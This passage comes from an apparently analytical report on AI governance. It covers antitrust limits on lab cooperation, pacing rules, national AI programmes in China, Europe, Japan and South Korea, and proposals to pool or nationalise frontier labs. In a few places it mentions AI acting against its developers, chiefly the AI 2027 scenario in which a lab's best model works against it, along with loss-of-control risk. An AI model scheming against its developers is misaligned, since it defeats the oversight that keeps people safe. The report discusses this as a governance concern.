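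Congress made joint research easier with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which it extended to joint production in 1993. The act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. Labs could use the act for a joint programme on testing or on methods of controlling AI. But it generally does not protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it would not cover a promise to slow down work on more capable models.

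Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would make a government lawsuit unlikely, but it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law discourages useful cooperation such as joint testing and information sharing. Clear guidance would help most with these kinds of cooperation. The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2026, and several submissions asked the agencies to protect joint safety work.

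### Guidance or an exemption

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether labs needed special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) does not name the respondents or give their number, so it is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

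Their reasons differed. One respondent warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that limited competition. Another thought the developers had already shown they would not put safety first, and recommended regulating them directly. One expert cited the engineers' case and feared that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would have to consider other social goals too. That respondent still wanted guidance, because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one respondent would accept either an exemption or guidance, and worried about a slippery slope without one or the other.

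Critics outside the Chamber's group were harsher. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes ways to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues more broadly that AI companies are asking for their own regulator, immunity from collusion law and protection from state laws, all of which would free them from ordinary legal limits.

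An exemption could do harm by helping labs avoid competing on price, since they might have to share their training plans and release dates to agree on a pace. Having a government official in the room and keeping a public record would reduce this danger. Limiting the exemption to information about tests and incidents would also reduce it, but would do less to slow the race, because labs can't coordinate their pace without discussing it.

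### A binding rule at home

A law could slow the labs without an agreement between them. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop work when a model reached a certain level of danger, labs that obeyed would not be conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but thought in June that Congress was unlikely to adopt it soon.

The AI Futures Project's August proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, include a rule of this kind. As Gan describes it, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, the government would set a limit, and each company would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that its risk was below the limit. The group guesses that such a rule would cut the risk of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan's model uses that guess as an input, so its results can't confirm it.

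Under this rule, a lab could move ahead only if its assessors were satisfied, so better safety research would help it win. But nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe precisely. If labs chose and paid their own assessors, they would look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

A limit on research compute, like the common rule in Gan's model, would avoid the need to estimate risk and would apply to a lab however confident it was in its own safety. But inspectors would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, and the two often overlap. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful.

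Amodei moved from voluntary agreements towards legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by then. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

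The federal government has already delayed some models without such a law. In mid-2026 it applied export controls that led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune reported that officials did this with few rules and little openness. Under a statute, the labs would at least know in advance what they had to do. A statute could also cover models that a lab used only internally, which limits on releases do not slow down.

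### Whether a domestic rule helps the foreign rival

In August, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, made the main objection to any American rule. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected it to delay models awaiting tests and to put the United States at a disadvantage, because China would not accept similar limits.

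To see how serious this is, suppose Chinese labs are seven months behind American labs, their average gap in Epoch AI's index, and keep advancing at their current speed whatever American labs do.

| Speed of American labs under the rule | Time until China draws level | American progress by then, in months at full speed | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 28 months | 21 months | 7 months |
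| Half | 14 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | 9.3 months | 2.3 months | 7 months |

However strict the rule is, the extra time before China catches up equals the lead of seven months, which is less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. A purely American rule could therefore achieve only part of what he wants, unless the lead grew or China also slowed down.

China might slow down even without an agreement. Its labs learn from American models and published methods, so they would have less to copy if American labs slowed down. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which could lengthen the American lead. Neither effect is certain, and the best Chinese labs might be able to keep advancing on their own once they are close to the frontier.

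Most of the danger in Gan's model comes near the end of the takeoff period, so seven extra months would do more good at that stage than earlier, when AI models are less dangerous. But the government would have to recognise the dangerous period when it arrived and still have a lead at that point.

If a merged American lab slowed down, China would catch up with it just as quickly as with separate labs that slowed down under a common rule. Sacks's objection is therefore a reason to prefer a merger to a common rule only if pooling the labs' resources makes their lead longer.

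An agreement with China would remove the seven-month limit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the two countries, in which case both could hold back if the danger was great enough and each could see the other's progress. Monitoring would be much harder than between American labs, since neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its companies. The two countries have made a small start. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

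## How China, South Korea, Europe and Japan have chosen

The United States has three labs at the frontier, and the American debate about slowing down starts from that fact. South Korea, Japan and European countries have no labs at the frontier, so their governments mostly ask how many developers they can afford to support. China has about a dozen strong developers and helps many of them at once.

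| Country or project | Firms with state support | How firms drop out | Is safety a condition of support? | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Many | They run out of money or change business | No, but public AI services need a security review | To lead the world |
| Europe | Mistral most visibly, and many others with small grants | Investors and grant juries decide | No, but EU law sets duties for all large models | Independence from American suppliers |
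| Japan | One joint company | It has no subsidised rival, but later payments depend on progress | Not a stated condition | Independence, and AI for robots |
| South Korea's tournament | Five at first, two at the end | The state eliminates them in rounds | Not a separate one | Independence, with performance close to the best |
| South Korea's frontier project | Undecided, perhaps one joint company | The state selects from bids | Not a stated condition | To match the best Chinese models |

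Safety was not the main reason for any of these choices, so they offer some evidence about cost and speed but almost none about whether labs are more careful when there are fewer of them.

### China's national team

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That November the Ministry of Science and Technology assigned fields to four companies: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. It gave SenseTime computer vision in 2018, and in 2019 it added ten more companies, including Huawei for basic software and hardware, to what people called the national team.

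The ministry's 2019 rules allowed, in principle, one company per field. But each company was supposed to build a platform that others could use, and competitors could still enter its field. The fields did not include general-purpose language models, which turned out to matter most. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both founded in 2023, built their language models without being on the team. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu now compete with them.

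The state has since spread its money widely. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). In March the national planning agency announced a venture fund for AI and other new technologies, which it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. Cities also invest in developers. The same month, state funds from Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, joined a 1 billion yuan investment in Zhipu, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai.

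This support leads to a lot of duplication, which the government has complained about. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. In August a planning official promised to prevent disorderly competition in AI. These warnings were mainly about wasteful local investment, and the leading developers are still separate companies.

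Weaker developers drop out without a government decision. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training very large models around the start of 2025, and many of its researchers moved to a joint lab with Alibaba.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register it, usually after a security review. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. The requirement applies whether or not a company gets state money, so it resembles a common rule for all firms. But reviewers look mostly for forbidden content, especially political content, and the rule does not cover models a company uses only for its own research. It therefore does little to slow a race towards more capable systems.

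### A French favourite and many European grants

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's closest equivalent to a national champion. The French state bank Bpifrance has invested in it, and President Emmanuel Macron has urged people to use its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, but €1.3 billion of that came from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models.

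France also helped Mistral by trying to weaken regulation. In late 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The final law was stricter, requiring developers of the largest models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whoever their investors are. Mistral later signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting these duties. A government with one favourite may have more reason to resist a common rule, because it would see a burden on that firm as a burden on the country.

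The EU divides its own money among many more recipients. In 2024 four start-ups shared a prize of €1 million and 8 million hours of computing time. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open language models, began in February 2025 with 20 organisations and a budget of €37.4 million, or less than €2 million per organisation. Mistral raised about 45 times that budget in its September funding round.

The EU has also proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five very large computing centres. These could give several developers enough chips without the EU having to choose a champion, although somebody would still have to decide which developers used the centres first.

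### Japan's joint developer

Japan has gone further towards a single developer. On 30 June 2026, its industry ministry chose a group of companies including SoftBank (News On Japan, *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*). The group can receive up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) over five years. According to Chen (2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*), it gets 387.3 billion yen in the first year, and later payments depend on its progress.

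The group's company, Noetra, has 44 investors, led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Its engineers come on loan from those four companies, a national research institute, the AI company Preferred Networks and other organisations, as NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) explains. Noetra plans to begin with a language model for reasoning, extend it to images, sound and video by fiscal 2028, and adapt it to physical environments by fiscal 2030.

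The ministry wants to rely less on American and Chinese AI and to use Japan's strength in manufacturing. The government hopes to have 10 million AI robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Noetra's model could help with that goal even if it was well behind the best American ones, provided it was good at controlling machines.

Noetra is a pooled but private project, and its members remain independent. The ministry had earlier paid for dozens of developers' computing through a programme called GENIAC. None of these developers was near the frontier, so combining their efforts did little to reduce dangerous rivalry.

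Japan's earlier research consortia did somewhat worse when their members sold competing products. That should be less of a problem for Noetra because many of its investors are manufacturers that want to use the model. But the ministry has no equally well-funded Japanese developer to compare Noetra with, so if progress is slow, it may find it hard to tell whether Noetra is performing poorly or the problem is difficult.

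The timetable is also slow for a race. Noetra will start on rented computers. Its own centre, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, is not expected to open until June 2028, two years after the ministry chose the group.

### South Korea's tournament

South Korea made its developers compete for state support. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the country launched the contest in June 2025 and initially chose five teams. The goal was a Korean model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's best. Each team gets access to Nvidia chips. After each round, the science ministry evaluates the teams' models and eliminates some teams.

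| Evaluation | Teams eliminated | Teams in the next round | Chips for each team in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI | Four, after Motif Technologies joined | About 768 |
| August 2026 | Motif Technologies | LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage | About 1,000 |
| February 2027 (planned) | One of these three | Two | About 1,000 |

A tournament supports several approaches while nobody knows which will work, then gives more resources to those that do best. This order makes sense if early work is mostly a search for good ideas and later work is mostly engineering. It also lets the state see working models before choosing a champion. The losers remain independent and can continue with private money.

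South Korea has not concentrated its resources very much, though. The four teams in the second round had a total of about 3,070 chips, the three in the next round have about 3,000, and the two finalists will have about 2,000. Each remaining team gets only 30 percent more chips than it had when there were four teams, because the state does not give the remaining teams most of the eliminated teams' chips.

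The first evaluation showed that a tournament can have strict entry conditions. The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, regardless of its scores, for using a component of Alibaba's Qwen model, because a Korean model was supposed to be independent.

For the second evaluation, the ministry gave 40 points to benchmark tests, 35 to expert reviews and 25 to users' opinions. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the gap between the best and worst teams was 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert reviews and 5 on users' opinions. A different team came first in each category. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, so evaluators took some account of safety, though it was not a separate category.

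Motif lost even though its model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index at the time, the highest from outside the United States and China. It scored 47, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. Motif filed a formal objection asking the ministry to publish detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry said Motif's model was less useful in practice. The same three teams were still in the contest in October.

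The ministry's formula helps explain this result. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026), a Korean report on the August briefing. If the ministry converted the scores in direct proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth just 4 points in the final total, and a lower mark from users could cancel it. The ministry removed the team with the best test results from a contest meant to approach the frontier, though it may have been right to value usefulness.

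### Why teams might cut corners before an evaluation

Each elimination round gives teams a small prize to compete for by a deadline. A team that postpones safety work can spend the time raising its test scores, and if it is eliminated, it may never have to do that work. How tempting this is depends on how close the team is to the cut-off.

In this made-up example, skipping a month of safety testing adds one point to a team's score. The final result also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of two points. Survival is worth 40 billion won (about $30 million), the government's estimate of the cost of renting one team's chips for six months.

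| Team's expected score | Chance of survival if it does the safety tests | Chance if it skips them | Value of skipping | How often inspectors must catch a team that skips to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points below the cut-off | 7% | 16% | 3.7 billion won | 58% |
| At the cut-off | 50% | 69% | 7.7 billion won | 28% |
| 3 points above | 93% | 98% | 1.8 billion won | 5% |

A team at the cut-off gains the most from skipping the tests. The last column assumes that the state disqualifies any team it catches and never disqualifies a careful one. Under that assumption, inspections that caught only a third of violations would deter the team at the cut-off, which has a good chance of surviving without skipping the tests, but not a team that expected to lose.

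The Korean scores were close, so several teams probably had reason to worry about the cut-off. A larger contest would have fewer teams near elimination at first, but more would face pressure as the field narrowed. The state could reduce the temptation to neglect safety by evaluating teams at unpredictable times, or by requiring an outside safety test, as it already requires independence.

Teams can also improve their scores without making a better model. During the second evaluation, some people accused participants of tuning their models to published tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and 안 reports that the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or of tuning too closely to the tests. The finding doesn't show whether any team neglected safety, which would be harder to detect from test scores.

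### From a tournament to a pooled project

In 2026 the South Korean government began to doubt that a domestic contest could produce a frontier model. Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung asked the participating companies whether the state should give each of them more chips or pool everything. They said competing at the frontier would need something closer to pooling, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Ryu also admitted that the contest had stigmatized the losing companies.

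The government therefore planned a separate frontier project for 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment. About 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won would pay for training data. Companies would have to raise matching private money.

Even this would leave South Korea far behind the American labs in computing power. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete with them on equal terms and chose the best Chinese models as the target (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). South Korea has a much stronger reason to pool resources than America would, because no Korean company can pay for a frontier effort alone, whereas three American companies already do.

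The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that the government had first thought of giving the work to the tournament's two finalists. It changed its mind because giving them 10,000 chips instead of 1,000 could look like favouritism. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that the government decided to hold a new selection and buy shares instead of giving grants. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, still warned that a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could become a privileged monopoly.

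The government had not decided by then whether to create one joint company. IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, reports that single firms, consortia and special-purpose companies can all bid. The winner could be known in February 2027, the same month as the tournament's last elimination. The three remaining teams may therefore be preparing for both the tournament and a second contest with a much larger prize.

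The tournament will continue, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, who expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds. Another academic, Choi Kyoung-jin, recommends upgrading existing models where possible and warns against paying twice for the same data.

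The public money was to come from a new Future Response Fund, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). Parliament cut the fund's planned spending by 6.4 trillion won when it passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. 이데일리's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026) reports that much of the reduction came from moving 11 programmes, including marriage and childbirth grants, to other accounts. The frontier project was apparently not the main target.

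## Proposals to pool national labs into one project

South Korea is considering a joint developer mainly because of the cost. Most proposals to pool American labs are motivated by national security instead. They range from paying labs to go faster while leaving them all independent to putting all frontier development under one owner. That owner could still run several competing laboratories, as the United States did with nuclear weapons.

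### A Manhattan Project by contract

The best-known official proposal is in the *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The report's first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose. That project was a single programme under an army general, and the government owned its factories. The Commission would instead let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. A chipmaker that could not fill all its orders on time would have to fill the DX-rated ones first.

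The Commission's recommendation does not require any lab to merge or hand over its models. Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Reuters) that the Commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy. If several labs won contracts, they would still be open rivals, but with more money. The recommendation also sets no safety conditions, and its stated purpose is to win a race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make AGI more dangerous if there are too many labs.

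### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a much closer union in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028 because it will not leave such a militarily powerful technology to a start-up. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). The labs, the big cloud companies and the government might then form a joint venture, with the government as the main customer, as the Pentagon is for Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity.

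Private investors could keep their shares under this plan, but the state would direct the work. Companies would return to civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed. Aschenbrenner's example is Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. The comparison is imperfect because an airliner cannot do a bomber's job, whereas the same AI system might design both medicines and weapons. The government would therefore have to decide which of the system's abilities to release.

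China is central to the argument. Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese spies could copy a private lab's models and that only the state can stop them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls it almost certain that China has already penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to be able to use part of its lead for safety work, which competing labs could do only if they coordinated.

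A common rule could also make the labs coordinate. Aschenbrenner considers regulation but expects it to be too slow for a year in which AI changes every week and leaders have to act on ambiguous evidence. The need for speed is a good reason to want someone who can order a pause within days, but a weaker reason to merge the labs, because Congress could give a regulator that power, along with inspectors inside each lab.

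Aschenbrenner presents the Project mainly as a forecast. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecasts with events up to May 2026 and found no voluntary merger, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no emergency order for such a project. Some of the deadlines run to 2028, so the forecast could still come true.

Some researchers who take superintelligence just as seriously oppose the plan. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate a national project high on the risks of loss of control, war and a lasting bad regime, and low on the risk of misuse by outsiders. They rate lightly regulated private labs high on loss of control and misuse, and medium on the other two. On these ratings, a merger would make it harder for terrorists to get dangerous AI but increase the danger of war and dictatorship. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers who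 favour an international halt.

### Giving the leader everyone else's chips

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes a merger that mainly pools computing power. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has 10 percent. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain discovers that its best model is working against it, replaces the model with a safer but weaker one, and so loses its lead.

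The president then uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain now has half the world's AI compute and five times as much as DeepCent, up from twice as much. The other companies' leaders agree in return for concessions, including places in the project. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, must approve any change to the rules the AI follows.

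In this scenario, the merger gives OpenBrain 2.5 times as many chips, so it could do as much capability research as before with 40 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety. But the extra chips don't fully make up for the slowdown from switching to a safer model. The dangerous model made AI research 70 times as fast, while its first replacement made it only 20 times as fast, a drop by a factor of 3.5.

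The AI Futures Project does not recommend pooling the labs, and the idea assumes a single leading lab, which no longer matches the industry. By early 2026 several companies were competing for first place, so the group published a variant scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which three American labs are a month apart. A president who wanted to give one lab all the others' chips would have no obvious choice.

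### Projects under one government or several

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers the most complete kind of pooling, in which the American government develops AGI under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this would be wise, but proposes ways to make it less dangerous. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of each new model. Separate teams would measure and manage the risk of catastrophe. Other staff would follow rivals' progress and develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI.

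Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that authoritarian states must not dominate the world through AI, but wants the project's leaders to be free to give up the race if they can't make AGI safe. The project would keep some competition between ideas by giving each approach to safety its own team, since nobody knows which will work.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which Lockheed Martin leads and several allies help to pay for. Allies that contribute more get more of the technology and a better chance to bid for subcontracts. The AI partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects.

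The main reason for including allies is that the United States can't make enough advanced chips without ASML's machines and Taiwan's factories. Belfield excludes China because of the risk of theft, but hopes that a clear allied lead would calm the race and later bring about agreements with rivals.

Belfield also ranks the partnership against private labs and a purely national project. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and preventing misuse by its owners. The national project comes first only for security, and it ranks below private labs for peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. Private labs are the most feasible, since they already exist. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. Belfield also concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

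Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives the most detailed plan, including a draft treaty. It takes its structure from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would own the models jointly and hire one or more companies to develop them. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them, but private firms could still train smaller models.

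The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and votes, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone, but choosing the developer or releasing a model would take two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all the other founders would together have 67 percent, just over the required two thirds. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and each founder could shut all of them down.

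China could buy shares and join. Countries that stayed outside would still receive part of the profits if they did no unapproved frontier training, but those that broke this condition would lose all trade in AI. A rival would therefore gain from not racing, which the purely American plans do not offer. In an earlier note, Forethought judged that merging American labs would probably do more harm than good. The international plan divides control among governments to address the main objection, but Forethought supports it only tentatively and still worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

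### Pooling only the first stage of training

A narrower proposal would pool only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. One closely supervised project would do all the pre-training above the current frontier and test the results for catastrophic dangers. The project could not sell anything to the public. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access to them.

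Customers would still have a choice of suppliers, and domestic labs would no longer compete to build the largest base model. Competition with China would continue. The plan depends on being able to separate pre-training from later training. Labs now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks after pre-training and learns from its successes. If companies could do this freely, they would still race each other. The project would also have to do some later training itself, including building AI research agents, to find out how dangerous a model could become. It would therefore hold some of the most powerful systems even though it had no customers.

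Labs could also pool their work without the state. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would judge whether these conditions were met, and when three labs are nearly level, each can believe that the others should help it. If OpenAI handed its staff and chips to a competitor, antitrust enforcers might treat the deal as a merger.

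| Proposal | Owner | What it pools | What private firms could still do | Competition that remains at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Private investors | Public money and priority for supplies | Everything they do now | Between all the labs |
| Situational Awareness | Perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the state | Researchers, chips and models | Sell civilian products later | Between sellers of civilian products |
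| AI 2027 | OpenBrain, with officials sharing control | Most of the leading labs' compute | Work that needs less compute | Between approaches to safety |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The American government | All AGI development | Work below the frontier | Between approaches to safety |
| Belfield | The United States, allies and companies | Money, chips and training sites | Take part as partners | For subcontracts, if it copies the F-35 |
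| Forethought | Member countries and investors | Money and frontier training | Develop models for the project or train smaller ones | For the development contract |
| Pre-training project | One supervised body | Pre-training | Adapt models and sell products | Between more than five product companies |

### Legal and practical routes

Contracts are the easiest route because the government already buys AI, but a lab can refuse them. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company would not let the Pentagon use it without certain safeguards. Losing federal business hurt Anthropic's relations with the government but did not give the government control of the company's models.

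*AI 2027* describes pooling the labs through the Defense Production Act of 1950. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept contracts that national defence requires. A president might use it to send so many chips to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would give the government a monopoly even if it owned no labs. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, particularly without approval from Congress and the courts.

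The act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Labs could perhaps pool some of their work this way without a new antitrust exemption from Congress.

Outright nationalisation would almost certainly need a new law. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. In June 2026 investors were discussing values of about a trillion dollars each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Buying both at that price would cost as much as ten years of federal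 research and development spending, at about $200 billion a year. Google's lab is part of a much larger company, so the government would have to separate it first.

Researchers might resign or move abroad even if a government bought all three labs. Aschenbrenner expects the state to limit their freedom to leave, but such limits could discourage the best people from joining.

### State shares in AI companies

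A government can also own part of the labs without merging them. On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), OpenAI had suggested donating shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", an idea Sam Altman first raised with the administration in early 2025. Anthropic was not in talks.

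Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that the public should share the wealth because the companies trained their models on the public's work. According to Fortune (2026), his bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on each company's stock, payable in shares. The government would also get half the seats on each board and could block decisions it thought harmful. CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes Trump as saying that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart".

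Neither plan would merge the labs, but a large government stake in all of them could weaken the race between them. A shareholder that owns half of every lab gains nothing when one takes customers from another, so the government's directors would have no financial reason to support taking risks to get ahead. They could press every lab to slow down at once, much as a common rule would. A small stake without board seats would have little such effect.

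The opposite could also happen. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but doubt his method. They warn in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) that a government that profits from AI companies will want to relax rules and suppress competition. They argue that Norway's wealth fund has not made the oil companies it holds shares in greener, and that the state's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. If they are right, a state with large holdings in American labs would be slower to impose a limit on speed, especially if Chinese labs stood to gain customers.

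### The argument over public ownership

Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in August with *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the two companies may never make a lasting profit, because their models lose value within months and Chinese developers give similar ones away. They propose that, if investors abandon the companies, the government should turn their research divisions into national laboratories and public utilities should run their data centres. The new owners would give up the goal of replacing people with AGI and stop the costly competition over ever-larger training runs.

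The plan treats China as a low-cost competitor rather than an enemy in a race, so it does not need to move quickly. It also would not create a single national project, because Google would remain private. The plan's condition has not been met, since OpenAI's revenue is still growing fast.

Before the August essay, Schneier and Sanders had preferred a public competitor such as Apertus, a language model that Swiss researchers built on public supercomputers. They concede that Apertus is much weaker than the leading American models, so it would put pressure on prices and openness but hardly affect the race to the frontier. By November they were again concentrating on rules for private companies. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) begins with curbing the power of large technology firms and making data centres pay more of their local costs.

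In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization without waiting for a market crash. He treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich people should not control. He objects that a draft bill supported by Anthropic would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He also cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He complains that people outside the labs can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors.

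Adam Thierer rejects every version of public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation, and government shareholding or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He argues that under either, officials would end up deciding which firms to support and which technical ideas to develop, whereas in a market, people find out which ones work by trying many. He would address harms through broad taxes and general regulations.

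The evidence from other industries mostly supports Thierer on innovation. His argument is strongest against a single project that backs one technical approach, and weaker against equal shareholdings in several labs. But it isn't a reply to Ackerman, who thinks the labs are already moving too fast and would not count slower innovation as a loss. Giving inspectors access to every lab would address Ackerman's complaint about secrecy without changing who owns the labs.

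### One owner, several laboratories

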